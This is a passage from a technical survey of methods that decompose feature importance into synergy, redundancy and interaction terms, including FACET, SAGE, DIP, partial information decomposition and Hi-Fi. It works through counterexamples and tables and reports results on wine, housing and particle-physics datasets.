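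LDL has a synergy of 27% with LTG, the highest of any feature, but LTG has a synergy of at most 1% with any other feature. BCG X concludes that LTG is largely autonomous and that it makes little sense to consider LDL without it. The asymmetry is plausible because LTG is one of the two most important features in the model, so the same interaction can be a large share of LDL's contribution but a small share of LTG's. A synergy of 27% therefore does not mean that the interaction has much influence on the predictions. FACET can also report absolute synergy, as a portion of total feature importance, which is a more suitable measure of that influence.

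The redundancy between LDL and TC is 38% in both directions. TCH has redundancies of 22–32% with both LTG and HDL, but LTG and HDL overlap less with each other. BCG X infers that TCH shares different information with each.

FACET also draws a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which similar features join early. The distance between two features is one minus a symmetric version of their redundancy. FACET repeatedly merges the closest features or clusters, measuring the distance between two clusters by their closest members. In the diabetes model, LDL joins TC and HDL joins TCH. BCG X suggests exploring the effect of removing TCH and either TC or LDL, but gives no results for the smaller model.

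This rule for merging clusters can group features that have little in common. If TCH is close to both LTG and HDL, all three can end up in one cluster even though LTG and HDL are far apart. An analyst who kept only one feature from such a cluster could lose information.

### Redundancy and the cost of removal

BCG X says a redundancy of 1 means that "either feature can replace the other feature without loss of predictive power". We can test this interpretation on small models where the effect of removing a feature is known. The examples below are worked from the definitions and are not published findings. Ittner and colleagues do not specify how to fill in absent features, so we use the marginal value function. In each example, the model reproduces the target exactly.

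The first test uses the models x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Neither model contains an interaction, so the autonomy vectors are the SHAP vectors, which are x₁ and x₂ for the sum and x₁ and −x₂ for the difference. Their correlation is 0.9 for the sum and −0.9 for the difference, so redundancy, the squared correlation, is 0.81 for both models. Yet removing x₂ and retraining leaves 5% of the target's variance unexplained for the sum and 95% for the difference.

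The conditional value function does not help. With the orthogonality correction, it gives a redundancy of 0.46 for both models.

The missing information is in the sign of the correlation between the SHAP vectors, which is positive when the contributions usually reinforce each other and negative when they usually cancel. Reporting this sign next to the redundancy would warn analysts about pairs like x₁ − x₂. The 38% for LDL and TC has no sign, so it does not show whether their contributions usually reinforce each other or cancel.

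BCG X's interpretation is correct for an additive model of two features when the redundancy is exactly 1. Each contribution is then a fixed multiple of the other, so either feature is enough to reproduce the output. But the interpretation can fail when the redundancy is just below 1. For the model x₁ − x₂, if the features have a correlation of 0.99, the redundancy is 0.98, yet removing one feature leaves 99.5% of the output's variance unexplained.

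The second test is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁ in the dataset. The SHAP vector of x₂ is zero, so the redundancy of x₂ with x₁ is zero divided by zero, and the redundancy of x₁ with x₂ requires projecting onto a zero vector. If we count that projection as zero, x₁ appears completely independent, although x₂ could replace it without any loss.

The result changes if the model gives the copy any positive weight. The model 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ makes the same predictions as before, but the SHAP vectors now point in the same direction and the redundancy is 1. Like the other measures that examine only one model, redundancy therefore depends on which of several equivalent functions training produced.

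Exact copies can have a redundancy of 0 when the model uses both. For the model x₁ + x₂², the SHAP values are x₁ and x₂² − 1. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and both are standard normal, these values are uncorrelated, because x₂² is large for both large positive and large negative values of x₁. A projection detects only a linear relation between contributions, so it misses that each feature determines the other.

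| Model | Relation between the columns | Redundancy | Variance unexplained after retraining without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | correlation 0.9 | 0.81 | 5% |
| x₁ − x₂ | correlation 0.9 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ | exact copies | 1 | 0% |
| x₁ | exact copies | undefined | 0% |
| x₁ + x₂² | exact copies | 0 | 0% |

High redundancy between two features is a reason to try removing one of them, but a feature with low redundancy may still be replaceable. The calculation can save work by suggesting which pairs to test first, as long as the analyst retrains the model before relying on the result.

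### More than two features

The decomposition considers one pair of features at a time, which helps when a dataset contains duplicates. In the model ½x₁x₂ + ½x₃x₂, let x₃ be a copy of x₁, and let x₁ and x₂ be independent with mean zero. The method finds that x₁ and x₃ are fully redundant and that each is fully synergistic with x₂. A measure that compares x₁ with all the other features at once can miss this synergy because the duplicate already supplies it, as *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) points out. However, the shares for different partners cannot be added together, since the synergy of x₂ is 1 with x₁ and also 1 with x₃.

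Comparing pairs is less useful when several features together can replace another. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with equal variance and x₃ is always their sum. We can remove x₃ without losing information, but its redundancy with each of the other two is only ½. If a column is the sum of ten such features, and the model adds up all eleven, the column's redundancy with each of the ten is only 0.1. An analyst looking for highly redundant pairs would not consider removing it.

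Interactions among three features can cause a more serious error. An example is again the parity of three independent bits, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. When the output is 1, each bit has a SHAP value of ⅙, each interaction value is ⅛ and each main effect is −1/12. When the output is 0, all the signs are reversed. All these vectors therefore lie on a single line.

Without the orthogonality correction, every pair has a synergy of 1, which reasonably describes the model. BCG X also intends synergy to include indirect interactions across more than two features. But the correction reduces the interaction vectors to zero by making them perpendicular to the main effects. The method then compares three identical SHAP vectors and gives every pair a redundancy of 1. An analyst would conclude that any one bit could replace the others, although removing a single bit makes the output unpredictable.

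The main effects here are only shares of the three-way contribution, but the correction treats them as real effects of single bits and removes the interaction along with them. Pure three-way interactions may be rare in tabular data, but the example shows that a correction designed for correlated features can remove a real interaction when the features are independent.

### Published evidence and later work

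There appears to be no independent evaluation of the decomposition and no published applied study that reports how well its results held up. The available evidence is the constructed example in the paper and the examples in the software's documentation. BCG also describes a biopharmaceutical company that used FACET to find the settings with the largest effect on drug production and to study how those settings depend on each other, but gives no figures. Ittner presented the technique as "SHAP vector projection" in a 2022 conference talk (PyData, *Jan Ittner*, 2022).

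Version 1.1 of the software calculated the shares separately for several models trained on different parts of the data, averaged them and could report how much they varied. Version 2.0 examines only one model. This made it up to 50 times faster in many applications, but it can no longer report variation between models, which is most useful when features are correlated.

Oh mentions the decomposition as closely related to the labels for individual predictions, which also separate substitution from blocking, but does not include it in the experiments.

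A more direct test of redundancy would be to remove the supposedly redundant features and measure how accurate the predictions remain. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) does this for another method based on Shapley values, which represents the relations between features as a directed graph. The study masks the features that the graph identifies as redundant, and reports that methods without directions do not fully capture which features are interchangeable. Masking tests only the existing model, so a test for the purpose BCG X suggests, building a smaller model, would also require retraining.

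*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds features in random orders and plots the contributions of each pair against each other. For redundant features, the points form an L, because only the feature added first contributes. The method summarises each plot in a single score that runs from synergy, through 0 for independence, to +1 for perfect redundancy. A single score makes pairs easy to rank, but the three shares of Ittner and colleagues can also describe a pair that is partly synergistic and partly redundant.

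## Separating the effects of interaction and dependence on predictive power

FACET's shares describe how features move a model's output, but a feature can move the output a lot while making it less accurate. Suppose the target is x₁ and a badly fitted model outputs x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent and standard normal. Both have a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.8, yet the model would predict the target exactly without the x₂ term. A value function must include the target to show which features lower the error.

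### Predictive power as a game

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the predictive power of a coalition as the reduction in expected loss from knowing its features:

v(S) = loss of the average prediction − loss of the prediction given only the features in S

The prediction given S is the model's expected output under the conditional value function. SAGE values (Shapley additive global importance) are the Shapley values of this game. For the badly fitted model and squared error, the game is:

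| Known features | Prediction | Expected squared error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | x₂ | 2 | −1 |
| both | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |

In either order, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ subtracts 1, so the SAGE values are 1 and −1. They sum to zero because the full model is no more accurate than a constant.

Covert and colleagues also define a version that doesn't depend on a particular model, in which v(S) is the loss reduction achieved by the best possible predictor for each set of features. With squared error, this is the explained variance used for LOCO and MinShap:

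v(S) = Var( E(Y | features in S) )

Here Y is the target and E(Y | features in S) is the average of Y given those features. The two versions agree if the model is the best possible predictor.

Shapley effects instead divide up the variance of a model's output. They come from the study of computer simulations, where the output is the quantity of interest and there is no separate target. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes them as easy to read as percentages because they are positive and sum to one. For the badly fitted model, both are ½, which hides the fact that x₂ makes its predictions worse. With squared error, they equal the SAGE values only if the model is the best predictor. Papers use these names inconsistently. For example, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* uses "conditional SAGE" for a game whose target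 is the model's own output.

A SAGE value is also the average, over all rows, of a feature's SHAP values for the loss. Covert and colleagues estimate it directly by sampling rows and feature orders. This took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every row separately.

To test the scores, they drew thousands of random feature subsets from five datasets and retrained a model on each subset. They then correlated the total score of the included features with the new model's performance. The correlation for SAGE was 0.99 for bank marketing, 0.98 for bike rentals, 0.96 for credit, 0.86 for breast cancer genes and 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. LOCO did far worse on the last two (−0.04 and −0.45), where other features can replace almost any single gene or pixel. However, the correlations for permutation importance were within about 0.003 of SAGE's on every dataset.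 The comparison also left out mean absolute SHAP, the usual ranking, so it doesn't show how much SAGE improves on it.

These experiments also drew values for absent features from the marginal distribution, although the definition uses the conditional one. As with SHAP values, the conditional function can credit features the model does not use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that most features then receive some importance, which makes the list of important features unmanageable.

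### Two targets with the same predictive power

A SAGE value is also an average over coalitions and has the weaknesses described earlier for two identical features. Reporting the predictive power of every subset avoids the averaging, but König and colleagues show that even this complete table can be the same whether or not the features cooperate.

The first target is x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and standard normal, so each explains half of the variance. The second is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, where the features have a correlation of 0.5.

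In the second case, someone who knows x₁ expects x₂ to be ½x₁, so the best prediction from x₁ is 1.5x₁ + (√6/2)x₁². The two terms are uncorrelated and x₁² has a variance of 2, so the prediction has a variance of 2.25 + 3 = 5.25. The target's variance is 3 from the linear part and 7.5 from the product, or 10.5 in total. Each feature therefore explains exactly half of it again:

| Known features | Share explained, first target | Share explained, second target |
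|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | ½ | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Any score computed from this table must be the same for both targets. Each feature's Shapley value, LOCO score, minimum contribution and maximum contribution are all ½.

The difference between the two targets matters when choosing a type of model, because an additive model can reproduce the first target perfectly but misses 26% of the second target's variance. It doesn't affect the decision to drop a feature, since dropping either one removes half of the explained variance for each target.

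Even when the correlation between two features is known, the variance they explain separately and together does not determine how much of it depends on their interaction. König and colleagues construct three more targets from features with a correlation of 0.5. In all three, x₁ alone explains about 70% of the variance, x₂ alone about 30%, and both together 100%. By their formulas, the share that an additive model cannot explain is 0% for one target, 10% for another and 27% for the third.

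### Subtracting the best additive model

The missing information has to come from another model. The method of König and colleagues, DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies), explains how two groups of features cooperate. Each group can contain one feature or many. The starting point is the cooperative impact, the difference between what the groups explain together and the sum of what they explain separately:

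Ψ = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2)

The next step is to fit the best predictor of the form g₁ + g₂, where g₁ uses only group 1 and g₂ only group 2, so features can interact within a group but not between groups. Subtracting this predictor from the best unrestricted one leaves the pure interaction, h.

Given the features of either group alone, h averages zero. If it did not, adding that average to g₁ or g₂ would improve the additive predictor, which was already the best. So h is uncorrelated with g₁ and g₂, and the variance explained by both groups is

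v(1, 2) = Var(g₁) + Var(g₂) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂) + Var(h)

With only group 1 available, h contributes nothing, and the best prediction is g₁ plus the average of g₂ given group 1. This gives

v(1) = Var(g₁) + Var(E(g₂ | group 1)) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂)

and v(2) has the same form with the groups exchanged. Subtracting v(1) and v(2) from v(1, 2) leaves

Ψ = Var(h) − [ Var(E(g₂ | group 1)) + Var(E(g₁ | group 2)) ] − 2Cov(g₁, g₂)

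The three terms are:

- The **interaction surplus**, Var(h), is the variance that no additive predictor can explain. It is never negative.
- The **cross-predictability**, in square brackets, is how much of each group's effect the other group can predict. It always lowers the cooperative impact.
- The **covariance**, 2Cov(g₁, g₂), is positive if the two effects tend to reinforce each other and negative if they tend to cancel. A negative covariance raises the cooperative impact.

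The last two terms are zero if the groups are independent.

For the target x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, the interaction surplus is 2.70, the cross-predictability is 0.74 and the covariance is 1.96. Since 2.70 − 0.74 − 1.96 = 0, the benefit of the interaction exactly cancels the overlap caused by the correlation. As shares of the target's variance, the three terms are 0.26, 0.07 and 0.19.

Most of the product √6·x₁x₂'s variance of 7.5 does not count as pure interaction, because positively correlated features often have similar values. Their product then resembles x₁² or x₂², which an additive predictor can use. The size of a pure interaction therefore depends on the data as well as the formula.

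### Three examples with exam points

König and colleagues illustrate the terms with students' exam points. Each example has two binary features, and each feature equals 1 for half of the students.

In the first, x₁ records whether a student did the homework and x₂ whether the student studied for at least ten hours. The two agree for 75% of students, and a student's points are 4x₁ + 4x₂. Students who did the homework average 7 points, because three-quarters of them also studied. The others average 1. The two groups are equal in size, so the gap of 6 between their averages gives a variance of 6²/4 = 9. Homework alone therefore explains 9 of the total variance of 12, and so does studying alone.

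The second example replaces studying with attendance at a review session. Students who did the homework tend to skip the session, so the features agree for only 25% of students, and the points are 4x₁ + 2x₂. Three-quarters of those who attended have 2 points and the rest have 6, an average of 3. Three-quarters of those who did not attend have 4 points and the rest have none, also an average of 3. Attendance alone therefore does not help predict the points, although attending adds two points for every student.

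The third example again uses homework and studying, but either one is now enough for full points. The score is 7 if at least one feature is 1 and −1 otherwise. The score equals 4x₁ + 4x₂ plus a pure interaction that is 3 when the features differ and −1 when they agree.

| | Homework and studying | Homework and review session | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(1) | 9 | 2.25 | 9 |
| v(2) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
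| v(1, 2) | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Cooperative impact | −6 | 0.75 | −3 |
| Interaction surplus | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cross-predictability | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Covariance | 4 | −2 | 4 |

The cooperative impact alone would be misleading in the second and third columns. The 0.75 comes entirely from dependence, while in the −3 a larger overlap masks an interaction.

The features in the third column can replace each other, yet their interaction surplus is positive, so "interaction" in DIP does not mean that features need each other. OR and AND have the same interaction surplus, 1/16, when the input bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Distinguishing substitution from blocking for a particular student would require a local method such as Oh's labels.

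### Features that help only in company

Attendance at the review session is a suppressor variable. Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, credit the term to Horst (1941), who applied it to a variable that is uncorrelated with the outcome but correlated with another predictor, and that increases the explained variance. They use the broader term "enhancement" when two predictors together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. DIP extends the analysis from linear regression to any additive predictor, where a negative covariance indicates that the effects mask each other.

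FACET's redundancy lacked this sign. It was 0.81 for both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ when the features had a correlation of 0.9. In DIP, the cross-predictability is 1.62 for both targets, but the covariance is 1.8 for the sum and −1.8 for the difference. The cooperative impact is therefore −3.42 for the sum and 0.18 for the difference, which is 90% of the difference's variance of 0.2.

A suppressor need not influence the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so whether a reading is high depends on the patient's age. Suppose half of the variance in blood pressure comes from age and the other half determines the risk. Blood pressure alone then explains half of the variance in risk, age alone explains none, and together they explain all of it.

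According to DIP, age and the review session both have no predictive power alone, no interaction and a benefit from dependence. Yet attending the session raises a student's points, while age has no effect on the disease. DIP cannot distinguish these cases because they look alike in the data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) links suppression to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once their common effect is known, as smoking and earache did among gum chewers. It argues that measuring a feature's importance in the presence of other features requires causal knowledge.

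Dependence between features can also have no effect on predictive power. In another example from König and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are two-digit numbers that share their first digit, while their last digits are random and independent. The target is the sum of the last digits. The features have a correlation of 0.99, but all the dependence terms are zero because the target does not depend on the shared digit. Removing one of the features because of their high correlation would halve the explained variance.

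### Results for wine and house prices

A feature's LOCO score is its predictive power alone plus its cooperative impact with all the other features. DIP can therefore split the score:

LOCO = power alone + interaction surplus − cross-predictability − covariance

Separating the terms can show whether a column scores zero because it is useless or because other columns can replace it. Every term is zero for a useless column, while a replaceable column has positive predictive power on its own, which the dependence terms cancel.

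König and colleagues applied this to 6,496 wines with quality ratings and to 20,433 Californian districts with their median house prices in 1990. They measured all the terms on test data, using tree-based additive models in which they could allow or forbid particular interactions. The main results were:

| Feature | LOCO score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| residual sugar | among the highest | little power alone, but a benefit from dependence |
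| citric acidity | near zero | one of the best single predictors, but replaceable |
| longitude and latitude | the highest for housing | mostly interaction |
| ocean proximity and income | low | useful alone, but overlap with the other features |

Comparing residual sugar with one feature at a time showed a large benefit from its dependence with density. König and colleagues then checked this pair in the data. Sugar makes wine denser, and their correlation is 0.55. The correlation of sugar with quality is only −0.03, but it averages 0.17 among wines of similar density. The correlation of density with quality strengthens from −0.30 to −0.36 among wines with similar sugar content. Sweeter wines therefore tend to score better at a given density, but their higher density hides this when sugar is considered alone. This check supports the decomposition using only simple correlations, without relying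 on the same models.

Citric acidity overlapped most with volatile acidity, density and chlorides. An analyst who wants a smaller model could drop citric acidity, but someone studying what distinguishes good wines would be wrong to conclude from its LOCO score that it is unrelated to quality.

No similar check exists for the housing results, and the study doesn't test whether people reach better conclusions with the decomposition than with the original scores.

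DIP can also split SAGE values by decomposing a feature's contribution to each coalition and averaging the terms. The explanations were similar. Overlap with other features again reduced the values for citric acidity and ocean proximity, and interaction again accounted for much of the values for longitude and latitude. For residual sugar, however, interaction mattered as well as dependence. When few other features are available, a model may need an interaction to capture information that additional features would otherwise supply. The interaction surplus therefore depends on which features the comparison includes.

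### One division at a time

Splitting the features into two groups keeps the calculation manageable because it requires only three models besides the full one: one for each group and one additive model. On a laptop, König and colleagues decomposed all the LOCO scores of a dataset in about ten minutes. The SAGE values took about an hour and a half with 100 random feature orders.

Each result applies to only one division of the features. The surplus for longitude shows that it interacts with at least one other feature, but finding out which requires more comparisons. Comparing only pairs can also miss interactions. For the parity of three independent bits, no pair has any predictive power, so all the pairwise terms are zero. Comparing one bit with the other two correctly gives an interaction surplus equal to the whole variance, whereas FACET wrongly classifies the bits as redundant.

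*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the full functional decomposition to dependent features. It constructs the terms from basic functions adapted to the data's distribution, which leaves only their coefficients to estimate. The decomposition would show which features interact, but the number of possible terms doubles with each added feature.

When two features are exact copies, DIP has no unique way to split the effect of dependence into cross-predictability and covariance. König and colleagues prove that g₁ and g₂ are unique, apart from a constant, under conditions that include every combination of the two groups' values being possible. Copies violate this condition. If the target is x and both features are copies of x, the additive predictor can be x₁, x₂ or any mixture with weights that sum to one. With all the weight on x₁, the cross-predictability is 1 and the covariance is 0. With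 equal weights, both are ½. Their sum is always 1, so the total effect of dependence is still well defined. Near-copies are likely to make the estimated split unstable for the same reason. The main wine and housing results include only the total.

Estimation errors also affect the other terms. The interaction surplus is the difference in test performance between the full model and the additive one, so if the additive model fits badly for reasons other than missing interactions, the shortfall looks like interaction. Averaging over many coalitions does not necessarily reduce the error. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in a SAGE estimate includes the errors of the restricted models for all possible subsets.

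The derivation also depends on squared error, for which the variances of uncorrelated parts add. For classification, a common loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. With this loss, predictive power is the information that the features carry about the target, and the cooperative impact is the interaction information that Mohseni and colleagues measured in malware data. Splitting interaction information into synergy and redundancy is a separate problem.

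### The data or the deployed model

DIP describes what the best possible predictor could learn from the data, which may differ from what an existing model does. If a deployed model uses a distance in kilometres and ignores the same distance in miles, DIP still shows that the two columns overlap completely. This helps in designing the next model, but an auditor cannot use it to determine which column the current one uses. Aghilar and colleagues make this objection to methods that rely on retraining, and propose splitting LOCO into minimum and maximum gains to examine a deployed model directly.

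König and colleagues chose their focus because they want to learn about relationships in the data. They published the method at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, as *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attributions* (2025).

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, accept that LOCO is right to treat information shared between features as redundant when the aim is to select features. For finding every feature that carries a signal, as in the gene example of Catav and colleagues, they propose converting the features into independent hidden variables, measuring the importance of each variable, and attributing that importance back to the original features.

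Suppose the target is x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it. LOCO gives 0.19 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The formula that Du and colleagues use for linear models with normally distributed features gives 0.595 to x₁ and 0.405 to x₂, which here are also the Shapley values of explained variance. Their method avoids training a model for every subset, but it produces only one score per feature, so it does not separate interaction from dependence as DIP does.

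## Dividing importance into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Interaction information, which Mohseni and colleagues measured in malware data, equals synergy minus redundancy. A value near zero can mean that two features have little of either or a lot of both. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed measuring the two separately. Its framework, partial information decomposition, inspired later methods that divide a feature's importance into unique, redundant and synergistic parts.

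### Three equations for four parts

The mutual information I(Y; x₁) is the average amount by which knowing x₁ reduces uncertainty about the target Y. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Williams and Beer divide what two features reveal about the target into four parts: one that only x₁ provides, one that only x₂ provides, a redundant part that either provides, and a synergistic part that requires both. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

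I(Y; x₁) = redundant + unique₁

I(Y; x₂) = redundant + unique₂

I(Y; x₁, x₂) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Ordinary information theory supplies only the left-hand sides, which usually aren't enough to determine the four unknowns. They are enough for the XOR of two independent fair bits. Neither bit alone gives any information about the output, so if no part can be negative, the redundant and unique parts are all zero and the one bit of information is synergistic.

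If the target is a copy of the two independent bits, each feature alone provides one bit and both together provide two. The equations then allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit, as long as the synergy equals it. The natural answer is that each feature has one unique bit. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) describes another case, in which each feature contains two bits. One bit is common to both features and the others are independent. The target consists of the common bit and the XOR of the other two. Each feature alone again provides one bit and both together provide two, but the natural answer is now one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

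### Rival measures of redundancy

Williams and Beer supply the missing equation by defining redundancy directly. For each value of the target, they calculate how much each feature reduces the surprise of that value and take the smaller amount, then average these amounts over the target's values. When the target is a copy of two bits, each of its four values has a probability of ¼, and learning either bit raises the probability of the true value to ½. Each feature therefore provides one bit about every value, so redundancy is 1 bit.

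In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) object that each feature reveals a different half of the target, so the features provide equal amounts of information but not the same information. They add a requirement, called the identity property, that redundancy must equal the mutual information between the features when the target is a copy of them. For independent bits, this is zero. Their measure compares the probabilities that each feature implies for the target. It counts one feature's information as redundant only to the extent that a mixture of the other feature's predictions can reproduce it.

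Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead. They say x₁ has unique information if someone who sees only x₁ could make some decision better than someone who sees only x₂. Whether such a decision exists depends only on how each feature separately relates to the target, so they consider all joint distributions that preserve these two relations. The unique information of x₁ is the smallest amount of information about the target that x₁ adds to x₂ in any of these distributions.

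| Target | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both | Redundancy (Williams and Beer) | Redundancy (both later measures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of two bits | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| copy of two bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| common bit and an XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Williams and Beer also give an example in which the target has three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. One feature indicates whether the target is 2, and the other whether it is 1. Their measure gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, ⅓ of a bit of unique information for each feature and ⅓ of a bit of synergy. Under the identity property, redundancy is only 0.252 bits, each feature has ⅔ of a bit of unique information, and there is no synergy.

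The two later measures can also give different redundancies from each other. This happens for some weights when the features are two partly correlated dice and the target is their weighted sum, and Bertschinger and colleagues had no argument for preferring either measure. Not everyone accepts the identity property, either. *On extractable shared information* (2017) cites a game-theoretic example in which independent variables share some information about a target, although it considers a full bit of shared information too much for the copy.

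With three features there are 18 parts. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that any measure satisfying both Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property must then make some part negative in some cases. Suppose the features are two independent bits and their XOR, and the target is all three. Any two features determine the third, so the target contains only two bits of information. Each feature's bit is also available from the other two together, and the identity property implies that no two single features share information. This gives three separate redundant bits in a two-bit target, so another part must be −1 bit.

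The conflict remains even without the identity property. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that non-negative parts are incompatible with two rules modelled on ordinary information theory. One is that renaming values changes nothing, and the other is a chain rule for adding up information about a target with several components. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. A redundancy value in bits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

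### Using the parts to select features

The information x₁ adds once x₂ is known equals its unique part plus the synergistic part. This sum is the same under every measure and can be calculated with ordinary information theory. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) uses it as a feature's relevance. The paper's algorithm starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information, until the gain is no longer statistically significant. It then removes any selected feature that the others make unnecessary.

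In one test, the target was the sine of a hidden signal plus some noise. The candidate features were a noisy reading of the signal, a less informative reading, and the noise in the first reading. The algorithm chose the first reading and then its noise, which is unrelated to the target but helps to recover the signal. It rejected the less informative reading as redundant.

Adding one feature at a time can still miss synergy. In another test, points lay on two nested spheres, and the task was to tell which sphere each point was on. Combinations of coordinates provided significant information, but no single coordinate did, so under its stopping rule the algorithm would select no features.

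Synergy in bits also differs from interaction. Wollstadt and colleagues found both synergy and redundancy in a simple additive model. For example, a model might add two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Either feature alone provides ½ bit of information about the sum, and the other then adds one bit. By the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, this is ½ bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, although the function is additive and neither feature can replace the other. If we measure explained variance instead, each feature simply accounts for half of the total.

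### Hi-Fi: the smallest, standalone and largest gains

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, avoid this distortion by using squared error instead of bits. Their method is called Hi-Fi (High-order interactions for Feature importance). It extends LOCO by measuring how much a feature lowers the error of a retrained model in different contexts, where a context is any set of the other features. The standalone gain is the gain when there are no other features. The three parts are:

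unique = smallest gain

redundant = standalone gain − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − standalone gain

The three parts add up to the largest gain. MinShap uses the same minimum, and Catav and colleagues use the same maximum. Including the standalone gain distinguishes x₁ + x₂ from x₁ − x₂ when the features have a correlation of 0.9. As a share of the target's variance, each feature is 5% unique and 90% redundant for the sum, and 5% unique and 90% synergistic for the difference.

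Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the method on the target a₁ + b₁ + c + d₁d₂, plus a little noise. The model has seven inputs: c, d₁, d₂, and the features a₂, a₃, b₂ and b₃, from which it has to estimate a₁ and b₁. The features a₂ and a₃ have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with a₁ and −0.5 with each other. The features b₂ and b₃ relate to b₁ in the same way, but their correlation with each other is +0.5. If every variable has a variance of 1, the definitions give:

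| Feature | Standalone gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| a₃ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |
| b₂ | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| b₃ | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hi-Fi recovered this pattern from simulated data. Adding the parts across features would count some variance twice, because the synergistic parts of d₁ and d₂ describe the same unit of variance.

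The "synergy" in the table comes from an interaction for d₁ and d₂, but from dependence for a₂ and a₃. Both a₂ and a₃ rise with a₁ but tend to move in opposite directions, so each hides part of the other's effect. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues point out these two causes and describe DIP, which separates them, as complementary.

With only two features, Hi-Fi cannot detect both redundancy and synergy, because each feature has only one gain besides its standalone gain. It therefore cannot distinguish x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂ with a feature correlation of 0.5 from x₁ + x₂ with independent features, and classifies both features as purely unique in each case.

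### Searching for the contexts

With ten features, each has 512 possible contexts, and the number doubles with every added feature. Hi-Fi therefore builds the contexts greedily. To find the largest gain, it repeatedly adds the feature that raises the gain most, stopping when shuffled values of that feature could plausibly have produced the same increase. The search for the smallest gain works the same way, but adds the feature that lowers the gain most. Unlike the decomposed LOCO score in DIP, the selected contexts also show which features are responsible for the redundancy or synergy.

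Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues got the same results from greedy and exhaustive searches on their two real datasets. But the greedy search fails on the parity of three bits. The gain of any bit is zero until both of the others are in the context, so adding just one of them changes nothing and the search stops immediately. The unique, redundant and synergistic parts all come out as zero, although every bit is needed to determine the parity.

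### Wine, particles and mortality

The first real dataset contains the 6,497 wines that König and colleagues also used. In a linear regression, density had the largest unique part, and density and residual sugar were the most synergistic features. This agrees with the finding that sugar and density mask each other's relation to quality. Because a linear regression has no interactions, all of this synergy must come from dependence between features.

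The unique part of a feature's importance depends on which other features the analysis includes. This analysis used ten features and left out alcohol, which the dataset also records. Alcohol is less dense than water, so density's unique part may include information about alcohol.

The other dataset comes from a physics simulation with 4,752,682 protons and pions, which the model had to tell apart using six detector measurements. Velocity had a large unique part, while momentum had a small one but was synergistic with velocity. The synergy makes physical sense because velocity and momentum together determine a particle's mass. The scattering angle and the energy readings had low LOCO scores, but Hi-Fi showed that they were informative and largely redundant with velocity and momentum.

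Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues extend the method to individual cases in *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025). They keep the contexts from the global search and calculate how much the feature reduces the squared error for one row. Suppose a wine's true quality is 7, and adding density changes the prediction from 5.8 to 6.2. The local gain is 1.2² − 0.8² = 0.8. If the true quality were 5, the same change would give −0.8, because density would have made the prediction worse. Averaging the local parts over all rows gives the global parts.

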